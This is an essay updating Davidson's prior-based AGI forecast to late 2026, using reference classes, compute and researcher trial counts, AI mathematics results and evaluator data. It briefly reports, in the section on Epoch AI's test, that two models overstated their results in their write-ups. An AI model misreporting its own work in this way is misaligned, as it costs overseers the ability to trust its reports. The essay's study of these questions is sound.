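A simpler option is to drop the weights and report a range. If the first-trial probability can be anywhere from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 lies between 1.5% and 8.9%. Martin and colleagues explain that such lower and upper probabilities are usually interpreted as prices. The forecaster would pay at most 1.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by 2036, would sell one for no less than 8.9 cents, and would not trade at prices in between.

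Ranges like this can respond slowly to evidence. In 1956 the same set gave AGI a chance of between 1.6% and 14% over the following sixteen years, and 64 failures lowered the upper end but barely changed the lower end. At the extreme, a forecaster who starts with a range of 0 to 100% for every hypothesis learns nothing, because under the standard way of updating such ranges, a lower probability that starts at zero stays there whatever happens.

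Martin and colleagues propose a way around this that needs no prior. For each possible chance of success per trial, they calculate the probability of a result that fits that value as badly as the actual result does, or worse, much as in a significance test. They keep the values for which this probability exceeds 5%. The kept values include the true chance at least 95% of the time, whatever it is. For ten successes in ten trials, they are all the values from 73.3% to 100%.

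The same calculation for 64 years without AGI allows any yearly chance from 0 to about 4.7%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 could be anywhere from 0 to 54%. The failures alone rule out very little. Davidson's high forecast of 18% is lower than 54% because of the reference classes, the trial definitions and the weights.

When Martin and colleagues need a single number, they choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. For runs of up to thirty identical results, this estimate either equals the answer from Laplace's uniform prior or lies between that and the answer from the Jeffreys prior. If this also holds for runs of 64, the chance of AGI in 2021 would be between 1/130 and 1/66, well above the 1/364 that Davidson's central values give for calendar years. Because the method uses no prior knowledge, it brings back much of the optimism that led Davidson to reject Laplace's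 rule. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that assuming no prior knowledge is usually unrealistic, and they are still working on how to combine their approach with partial knowledge, such as a rough idea of how long ambitious research programmes take.

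## Checking the method on other goals

The general rule isn't specific to AI, so anyone can apply it to other goals and see whether the answers are believable. If 1/50 is a fair first-trial probability for AGI because a serious field is trying to build it, then 1/50 should be roughly fair for other technologies with serious fields behind them, and the forecasts have to make sense together.

### Ten technologies at once

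Davidson runs a version of this test. He assumes that research fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. From this he derives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If he instead expects fewer than 0.25 to arrive, the limit falls to 1/300.

The expected number of breakthroughs is the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the technologies depend on one another. At a constant 1/100 a year, ten technologies over ten years would produce 10 × 10/100 = 1 breakthrough, twice what the looser limit allows. But past failures lower the yearly chance. With one virtual success and n failures so far, each technology has a chance of 10/(N + n + 9) of arriving in the next ten years, so the expected number from all ten is

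100/(N + n + 9).

Setting this to 0.5 gives N + n = 191, and setting it to 0.25 gives N + n = 391. If each technology has already had 64 years of failure, as AGI had in 2020, the limits are 1/127 and 1/327, close to the published 1/100 and 1/300. If researchers have only just begun to pursue each technology, the limits are 1/191 and 1/391.

| First-trial probability | Expected breakthroughs in ten years, no past failures | Expected breakthroughs in ten years, 64 past failures |
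|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 1/50 | 1.7 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1/300 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Laplace's rule fails badly for new projects, since it expects nine of the ten to succeed within a decade. The central value of 1/300 is almost exactly at the stricter limit. It does less well when trials are defined by the number of researchers instead of years. If all ten fields had grown as fast as AI research, the expected number of successes at 1/300 would rise from 0.27 to 0.52, slightly above even the looser limit. Few fields grow that fast, so this result doesn't refute the 8% forecast, but it is a reason to be careful about applying it widely.

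The 0.5 and the 0.25 are Davidson's own expectations, so the test compares one judgement with another. Waiting ten years to see what happens would also provide little evidence, because if the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of a decade with no breakthroughs is 76% at 1/300 and 55% at 1/100.

The result also depends on what "transformative" means. When Davidson used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his standard, he put the yearly chance of any such development below 1/130. If all ten technologies met that standard, their combined yearly chance would have to stay below 1/130, leaving about 1/1,300 for each and a 1.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If they are merely important, the limits of 1/100 and 1/300 are more reasonable, but then the ten are less like AGI. Davidson considers the test highly relevant in principle but hard to do cleanly, and he gives very little weight to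 the exact numbers.

### Miracles and alchemy

A harsher test uses goals that hardly anyone expects people to reach. If an event has failed to occur in each of the last 2,000 years, Laplace's rule gives it a 0.8% chance of occurring in the next sixteen. Applied to a thousand different miracles with that record, the rule predicts that about eight will occur in those sixteen years. Starting at 1/300 only lowers this to about seven, because the starting value hardly matters after 2,000 failures.

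Davidson replies that other goals need other inputs. For turning lead into gold, he would use a much earlier start date and perhaps a much higher initial probability that the goal is impossible. He also notes that very few people are working on it now. If the count starts 1,700 years before 2020, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 4.2% for AGI. If the forecaster also starts with a 50% probability that the goal is impossible, the failures raise that probability to 87%, and the forecast falls to 0.1%.

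The lack of researchers lowers the chance of success further. Only years of sustained research count as trials, so a year in which nobody seriously works on alchemy adds no chance of success. For consistency, such years in the past shouldn't count as failures either. Most miracles have no research field, so they have no trials.

This answers the charge of absurdity, but it relies heavily on what people now know about chemistry. Suppose a forecaster at the beginning of alchemy had given even odds that it was impossible, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 if it was possible. They would have given it a 12.5% chance of success within its first century. That might have been a sensible belief at the time, but it was much too hopeful. For AGI, the method likewise relies on experts being right that the goal is feasible.

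The inputs also need changing for less fanciful subjects. Davidson suggests that one could in principle apply the framework to a socialist revolution in the United States. If we borrow the 1/300 used for AGI and count from the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, we get a 3.3% chance by 2036. The first reason to doubt that number is that the 1/300 comes from the history of technology and has no obvious bearing on revolutions.

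### How long conjectures stay open

Only one of the four reference classes, mathematical conjectures, rests on a systematic collection of cases. AI Impacts, a group that gathers historical evidence relevant to AI forecasting, studied how long conjectures take to resolve. In 2014 it searched Wikipedia for conjectures and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). It updated the list in 2020.

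The group then used the Kaplan–Meier method, which is common in medical research, to estimate the share of conjectures still open at each age. The method includes unsolved conjectures, so one posed in 1950 and still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least seventy years. Looking only at solved conjectures would leave out many of the hardest and make the typical wait seem too short.

The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. The yearly chance of resolution is therefore ln 2/117, or 0.59% (about 1/170).

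An exponential curve also means that this chance stays the same however long a conjecture has been open. Under the general rule, with one virtual success and a starting chance of 1/170, the yearly chance would instead fall to 1/287 after 117 years of failure. Perhaps famous conjectures are all about equally hard, in which case a forecaster should use many virtual successes for them. Or perhaps the hard ones last longer, but growth in the number of mathematicians has offset the fall in the yearly chance. Bergal's curve sorts conjectures by age, not by date, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

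The choice changes the forecast when the 1/170 figure is applied to AGI. Starting at 1/170 with one virtual success gives a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036. Matching the half-life, so that the median wait is 117 years, gives 8.1%. A constant 1/170 gives 9.0%. All three are well above the 4.2% from Davidson's central calendar-year rule, although he considers the reference class behind the 1/170 figure the least relevant of those he uses.

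Bergal lists several biases in the sample. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the rate look too high, or ones that were hard, which would make the rate look too low. The last hundred years contain few data points, and the fit leaves out the final one, at 750 years, because the share still open is zero and has no logarithm. The 1/170 figure is better supported than the other starting values, but it comes from conjectures famous enough to be on Wikipedia.

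### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems began settling such problems much faster. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, and so probably impractical. In November AI systems disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

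The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, had gone unsolved for 166 years by the start of 2026. With one virtual success and a first-year probability of 1/170, the general rule gives a 1/336 chance of a solution in 2026 and a median remaining wait of 335 years.

That example is biased against the rule because it uses a problem picked after AI had solved it. Most reports of AI mathematics have the same defect. OpenAI describes the ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) as a selection. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, but it doesn't list failed attempts. In April, the mathematician Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". "Scattered"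 is out of date after the autumn's results, but calculating a yearly rate still requires knowing how many problems were open.

The Unique Games Conjecture, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were all resolved within about eight weeks. If each open conjecture had a 1/170 chance of being resolved per year, there would have to be about 3,300 of them for us to expect three resolutions in that time. Mathematics doesn't have thousands of open conjectures as famous as these, so selection can't fully explain the three results.

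A better test uses a list fixed in advance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

| Period | Problems open at the start | Solutions expected at 1/170 a year | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to the end of 2025 | 7 | 1.0 | 1 (the Poincaré conjecture) |
| 2026 | 6 | 0.035 | At least 1 (the Riemann hypothesis) |

The rate from Wikipedia's conjectures worked very well for a quarter of a century. For 2026, it gave a 3.5% chance of any solution and, if the problems were independent, only about a 0.05% chance of two. A second solution may follow, since Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was nearing a solution to another problem on the list.

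One success among six problems is weak evidence on its own. It suggests that 2026 brought about as much progress on the list as 28 ordinary years (170/6), but the 95% interval for a single event runs from less than one ordinary year to nearly 160. The case for a real change in the rate depends on combining this list with the other famous problems solved in the same months.

The Erdős problems would provide a larger test. A public website collects these questions, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and some remain unsolved. For every hundred problems open at the start of a year, a rate of 1/170 implies about 0.6 solutions by the end. AI's contribution needs to be counted carefully, because Scientific American reported that at an earlier stage language models mostly helped with these problems through a kind of literature search. If a search finds a forgotten proof, the problem was already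 solved, and the solution counts toward the year of that proof.

Calendar-year trials treat 2026 like any other year, although far more work went into these problems that year. For example, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of his project's results in a few months, whereas his team, without being experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two. Human effort also changed. Quanta Magazine (2026) described people outside academic mathematics becoming active on the Erdős site, one of whom had taken six months' leave to do mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

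A yearly rate estimated from the past assumes that effort will keep changing roughly as it has so far. The Millennium problems suggest that such a rate can be accurate for decades and then fail within months. This supports Davidson's decision to give weight to trials measured in research or computation.

His percentage unit responds to a jump in effort, but only slowly. Suppose total mathematical research normally grows by 4.3% a year, his figure for a typical field. For 2026 to count as 28 ordinary years, the total would have had to more than triple within the year, so AI systems would have had to do over twice as much mathematics as everyone before them. Whether they did depends on how one converts a model's work into researcher-years, and there is no agreed way to do that.

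More effort may also be only part of the explanation. The models of 2026 could perhaps do things that earlier researchers and models could not, which would have raised the chance of success per unit of effort. None of Davidson's trial definitions allows for that, because each assumes the underlying chance stays constant. In addition, a single unreleased OpenAI model produced the whole October collection, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat success on one problem as no evidence about the next.

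### Testing the method on the past

Davidson proposed checking the method against old predictions but did not do so in his report. One idea was to collect predictions made between about 1850 and 1920 of technologies that seemed highly ambitious or even crazy at the time, and find out what percentage came true. Another was to list what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, apply the method to each item, and see whether its probabilities were well calibrated. If they were, about a quarter of the goals it gave a 25% chance should have succeeded.

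Such a test could be quite informative even with a short list. Suppose researchers reached five of twenty comparable goals within a century of starting serious work. The expected number of successes would be about ten at a first-trial probability of 1/100, five at 1/300 and two at 1/1,000. If the goals were independent, five successes would be about fourteen times as likely at 1/300 as at 1/100, and about nine times as likely at 1/300 as at 1/1,000. The dates of the successes would also help to choose the number of virtual successes, since a small value implies a few quick successes and many very long waits.

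Making the list is the hard part, because predictions that came true are easier to find today than forgotten ones. It would be safer to take every prediction from a few books or magazines of the period than to search for memorable examples. Someone would also have to decide when serious work on each goal began, preferably without knowing how it turned out. Research also grew enormously during the twentieth century, so a success rate per calendar year from that period would already reflect that growth.

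## Updating the forecast to the end of 2026

Updating Davidson's forecasts requires deciding whether anyone has built AGI since the end of 2020. If no one has, the next step is to count the additional failed trials, measured in calendar years, computation and research.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In 2020 almost everyone would have agreed that AGI did not exist. By late 2026 some people think it does, and they have a reasonable case. AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for more than a century. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Davidson's definition also allows AGI to be a collection of specialised systems, and it refers to "virtually any" cognitive task, which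 allows some exceptions. Someone who takes AGI to mean software that outperforms a typical person at most intellectual tasks could fairly say that it has arrived.

But Davidson's standard requires AI to perform as well as *any* human, which means matching the best people in each field. Current systems still fall short in AI research, where developers have every reason to make them good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, reports that agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the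 four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal it would already have met if it had AGI in Davidson's sense.

So "no AGI yet" still holds under this definition, though less obviously than in 2020. Any remaining doubt should be included in the forecast, where it has a large effect. If the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6% assuming that it does not exist yet, a reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that it already does should put the total at about 7.5%, two thirds of which comes from doubt about the present.

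Someone who is sure that AGI arrived in 2026 no longer needs a forecast, but can still check how unlikely that arrival was under the model. At the end of 2020, the central calendar-year rule gave AGI a 1.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

### Six more calendar years

If 2026 ends without AGI, the number of failures since 1956 rises from 64 to 70, and ten years remain until the end of 2036. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is

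10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 = 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2026 | AGI by 2050, as of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.93% | 2.2% |

Each year that passes without AGI turns one future trial into a past failure, so the numerator of the 2036 forecast drops by one while the denominator stays at 379. Unless AGI arrives first, the forecast falls by about a quarter of a percentage point a year and reaches zero at the end of 2036, whatever else happens in AI laboratories.

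The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.64%, almost entirely because ten years are left instead of sixteen. Six more years without AGI are evidence that it is hard to build, but they lower the chance of AGI within ten years only from 2.68% to 2.64%. The chance for the next sixteen years, to the end of 2042, is still 4.2%.

Davidson suggested this kind of update in 2021 for any readers who thought the state of AI research ruled out AGI for the next five years. They could add the absence of AGI by 2025 to the record of failure, which lowered his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The size of the drop implies that his original forecast included about a 3.6% chance of AGI arriving in those five years. In 2021 the adjustment required a judgement about AI systems that the isolated forecaster could not make, but by 2026 the forecaster can make the adjustment from the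 yearly messages alone.

The 4.6% still relied on Davidson's 2020 projections of spending and research, however, and spending has grown much faster than some of them allowed.

### What happened to the compute assumptions

Davidson started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations and $4.6 million to train. He assumed that by 2036 the largest training run would cost $100 million, $1 billion or $100 billion, and that a dollar would buy 100 times as much computation.

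The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million. That is roughly 1,700 times the computation used for GPT-3 and about 107 times the cost.

| Largest run by 2036 | When developers passed it |
|---|---|
| $100 million (conservative) | Between 2023 and 2025 |
| $1 billion (central) | No known run has; on trend, early 2026 |
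| $100 billion (aggressive) | Not yet; on trend, late 2029 |

The date in the first row is approximate because the cost estimates are too. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to show that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. That would put GPT-4, at around $50 million, below Davidson's conservative figure and Grok 4 well above it.

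The trend dates assume that training costs grow 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's cost, the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). An older Epoch AI projection assumed growth of 2.4 times a year and still put the largest runs at over $1 billion by 2027. In July 2026, the most expensive run on Poleg's chart was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so either the largest runs cost less than the faster trend predicts or the more expensive ones are not public.

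Davidson also underestimated how fast the price of computation would fall. His hundredfold fall over sixteen years means that a dollar buys about 33% more computation each year. According to Epoch's trends page, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. On these cost estimates, the computation a dollar bought rose about sixteenfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compared with about fourfold at Davidson's rate.

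His conservative case allowed for a training run of about 6.5 × 10^26 operations by 2036. Because of these changes combined, Grok 4 reached three quarters of that in 2025.

### Recounting the compute trials

With Davidson's exchange rate of X = 5, each tenfold increase in training compute counts as about 11 calendar years in a typical research field. Grok 4's training run used 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's, so it adds 35 year-equivalents of failure to develop AGI, bringing the total from 193 in 2020 to 228.

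The number of trials still to come depends on spending and prices. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, a dollar will buy about 100 times as much in 2036 as it bought for Grok 4. Suppose the largest run then costs $10 billion, an assumed figure roughly midway, on a logarithmic scale, between Grok 4's cost and Davidson's aggressive case. Developers would cover another 3.3 factors of ten, or 36 year-equivalents, and the forecast would be

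36/(300 + 228 + 36 − 1) = 36/563 = 6.4%.

| Largest run by 2036 | As of end of 2020 | As of end of 2026, Davidson's price assumption | As of end of 2026, recent price trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7.0% | 0.2% | Already passed |
| $1 billion | 8.8% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| $10 billion | 11% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| $100 billion | 12% | 6.1% | 8.2% |

The third column falls steeply because it keeps Davidson's 2036 end points, and developers have already covered much of the distance to them. Faster growth than he expected therefore lowers the forecast unless one also moves the end point. The 0.2% comes from assuming that the largest run will hardly grow again before 2036, so it isn't evidence against AGI.

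Moving the end point requires a new forecast of spending, which is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and expects the trends behind that growth to continue through 2030. They cannot all continue to 2036, because if the cost of a training run grew 3.5 times a year, a single run would by then cost more than the world economy now produces in a year. Even a $100 billion run would cost about ten times what Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch's *The finances of AI*.

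Another limit, on the length of training runs, may arrive sooner. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading systems will reach this length around 2027. Removing that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, would reduce fivefold growth to about threefold, unless developers compensate with more chips.

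### What the largest run misses

The largest training run has become a worse proxy for the total computation used in AI research. Epoch AI estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work, which count as trials only if they set a new record for size.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers use large amounts of computation on experiments to find better training methods before committing to an expensive run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A forecaster who counts only record runs would find few trials in such a period, even though the field's total use of computation was rising quickly.

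Safety restrictions can have a similar effect. In August 2026 OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments, and the computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models. The restriction slowed work on OpenAI's most advanced models but barely changed its total computing use.

One alternative is to count all AI computation. Epoch estimates that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At X = 5, growth at that rate counts as a little over four year-equivalents per calendar year, compared with almost eight for fivefold annual growth in the largest run. But a first-trial probability chosen for record runs may not suit this broader measure, and the record of total computation does not go back to 1956.

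The known record may also be too low, because Epoch AI counts only announced models whose training compute it can estimate. If an undisclosed run had kept up with fivefold annual growth and reached 5.6 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, it would add about 11 year-equivalents of failure. With the 2036 end point unchanged, the forecast with $100 billion of spending would then fall from 8.2% to 6.2%.

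### Researchers, human and artificial

If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, as Davidson assumed, the chance of AGI by 2036 with researcher-based trials falls from 7.9% to 5.0%. With 7% growth the new figure is 3.8%, and with 16% growth it is 6.1%. Each forecast falls to ten sixteenths of its earlier value, as with calendar years, because past failures and future trials both build up at a constant rate.

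The harder question is whether work by AI agents should count as researcher-years. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its humans worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Jungco (2026) cautions in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how long agents run and does not mean that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

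Spending is another measure. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, which fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that such spending was doubling roughly every month. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, about what a well-paid researcher might cost. That would suggest counting each researcher's agents as one extra researcher, but list prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and researchers may use a cheap assistant wastefully.

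There is some evidence that agents remove real obstacles. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. One team stopped holding technical help sessions for colleagues because attendance had fallen. But agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

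Jones's model of research gives a reason not to count agents as researchers. If an agent is a tool, like a better microscope or programming language, its contribution is already included in φ, the exponent for how past progress affects present research, so adding its hours to the researcher total counts it twice. Davidson's compute rules also reflect part of the computing boom that makes the agents possible.

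This objection weakens as agents do more unsupervised work. A microscope cannot take over a project, and laboratories can buy more agents without training more people. The closer an agent comes to replacing a researcher, the more reasonable it is to count it as one. But judging how close it has come requires evidence about what AI can do, which the isolated forecaster does not have, so they cannot set the exchange rate between agents and researchers.

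The following table therefore adds assumed amounts of AI labour to the human research. With 11% annual growth, the total research done by the end of 2026 equals almost ten years of work at the field's current size, and humans will add nearly 18 more such years by 2036.

| Assumed AI labour across the whole field, 2027 to 2036 | AGI by 2036, researcher-based trials |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| 0.31 times human labour | 5.8% |
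| Equal to human labour | 7.2% |
| 3.1 times human labour | 9.7% |
| 10 times human labour | 13% |
| Starts at 0.31 times current human labour and doubles every year | 16% |

The 0.31 figure comes from counting each agent-day as a tenth of a researcher-day, and the 3.1 figure from counting the two as equal. Both are based on the assumption that the whole field uses agents as heavily as OpenAI did in August. This overstates how widely agents had spread, since OpenAI is one of the heaviest users.

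The forecast rises only to 16% even in the last row, where AI labour grows about a thousandfold, because each doubling of total research counts as the same number of trials. A reader who thinks AGI would be very likely after a thousandfold increase in research disagrees with weighting each doubling equally or with the starting probability, and cannot express that view by adding more agents to the count.

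### A new combined forecast

The new counts can go into the same weighted combination of rules that produced Davidson's central forecast. The initial weights stay the same, and only the record of failure and the projections change.

| Assumptions | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| As of end of 2020, Davidson's central inputs | 7.4% |
| As of end of 2026, same inputs | 3.1% |
| As of end of 2026, $10 billion run and recent price trend | 4.8% |
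| The same, with AI labour equal to human labour | 5.4% |
| The same, with AI labour that starts at 0.31 and doubles every year | 7.8% |

The first row is the reconstruction of Davidson's 8%. The drop to 3.1% is larger than the drop to 4.6% he calculated, partly because another year has passed and partly because much of the growth in computation came early. His central inputs allowed for computation to grow by 4.3 factors of ten between 2020 and 2036, and it had grown by 3.2 factors of ten by 2025.

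With the newer projections for computation, the forecast rises to 4.8%. About half of that comes from the biological anchors, which have had a mixed record. Grok 4 used 500 times the 10^24 operations at which the lifetime anchor gave even odds of AGI, so that anchor loses some weight. The evolutionary anchor implied a much longer wait and keeps about 16% of the total weight. It gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 and contributes 1.8 of the 4.8 percentage points.

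Without AI labour, the combined forecast for 2036 is about 3% to 5%. It returns to the 2021 figure of 8% only if AI agents count as researchers and their labour keeps doubling for a decade.

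## How much weight the prior deserves beside direct evidence

The updated calendar-year rule gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, without using any evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson offered such a figure only as a starting point, and accepted that it would be of little use once people could measure what fraction of the way to its goal a field had come and how fast it was progressing.

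To replace the prior, a forecaster needs to know both how fast AI is improving and how much it must improve to reach AGI. In 2021 nobody could measure either. By late 2026 several groups were measuring AI progress closely, including progress at AI research itself, but that alone is not enough to replace the prior.

### What evaluators have measured

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

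The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The newest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. At any of these rates, a horizon starting from 27 hours would reach a working year of 2,000 hours well before 2036, in autumn 2028 at the newest rate and in mid-2030 at the oldest.

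There is also evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one leading developer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

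The best evidence on the other side is Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Models were asked to match a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

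The comparison was with one published technique, a human success, rather than with a typical researcher's month of work. Most human teams given the same budget might also have fallen short. The test is also hard to repeat. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

Other evidence from the same autumn points the same way. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". In its *Technical primer*, the British government's AI Security Institute described a similar division of labour inside AI companies, where AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test ideas of their own, while people still set the priorities and judge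 which results to pursue.

### Why a trend can miss the goal

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This method works well where a computer can check the answer and badly where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up after the first reasoning models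 in 2024, but it similarly warns that this may not hold for tasks that are harder to check.

AGI in Davidson's sense depends on the tasks that AI does worst. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, that a system better than people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A rising average therefore doesn't show how close AGI is. Davidson's examples of what AI could not yet do in 2021 were being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. Time-horizon graphs are relevant only to scientific research, and only partly.

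The 50% success rate also matters. If a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task and completes 27-hour tasks half the time, it completes four-hour tasks about 90% of the time and is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Real models may not fail so evenly, but for an employer who needs 99% reliability, the relevant horizon is much shorter than the published one. If both horizons double at the same rate, the shorter one is about six doublings behind, or nearly two years at the current pace.

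A measure can also stop being informative when developers optimize for it. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the level of human experts. The leading models then scored so similarly that the test could hardly distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues also cite a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI help but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured speed is a reason to check reports of speed-ups against results.

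So one of the two requirements is met, since the rate of progress can be measured, at least on checkable tasks. But nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to AGI. With transistors, people measured the same quantity they wanted to predict. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how readily people treat a graph about software tasks as a countdown to the replacement of knowledge workers. Disagreement about the doubling time moves the predicted date of a given horizon by a couple of years, but disagreement about which horizon is enough for AGI could move the predicted date of AGI by decades.

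### Updating by odds

A forecaster who still wants to use the prior can combine it with direct evidence through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 2.6% is odds of 0.026 to 0.974, or 0.0267. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it will not. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. With a ratio of 10, the odds become 0.267, which is a probability of 0.267/1.267, or 21%.

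| Prior chance of AGI by 2036 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93% (first-trial probability 1/1,000) | 1.8% | 8.6% | 48% |
| 2.6% (first-trial probability 1/300) | 5.1% | 21% | 73% |
| 6% (1/100, or computation with $10 billion of spending) | 11% | 39% | 86% |

The odds in the last row are almost seven times those in the first, so the choice between those priors matters about as much as whether the evidence gets a ratio of 3 or 20.

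The ratio is hard to estimate because it requires imagining 2026 in a world where AGI is not near. Almost everyone can picture impressive systems leading to AGI, but the worlds where AGI is not near include some where it arrives in 2037, which would probably look the same today, and some where it takes another three centuries, which might look very different.

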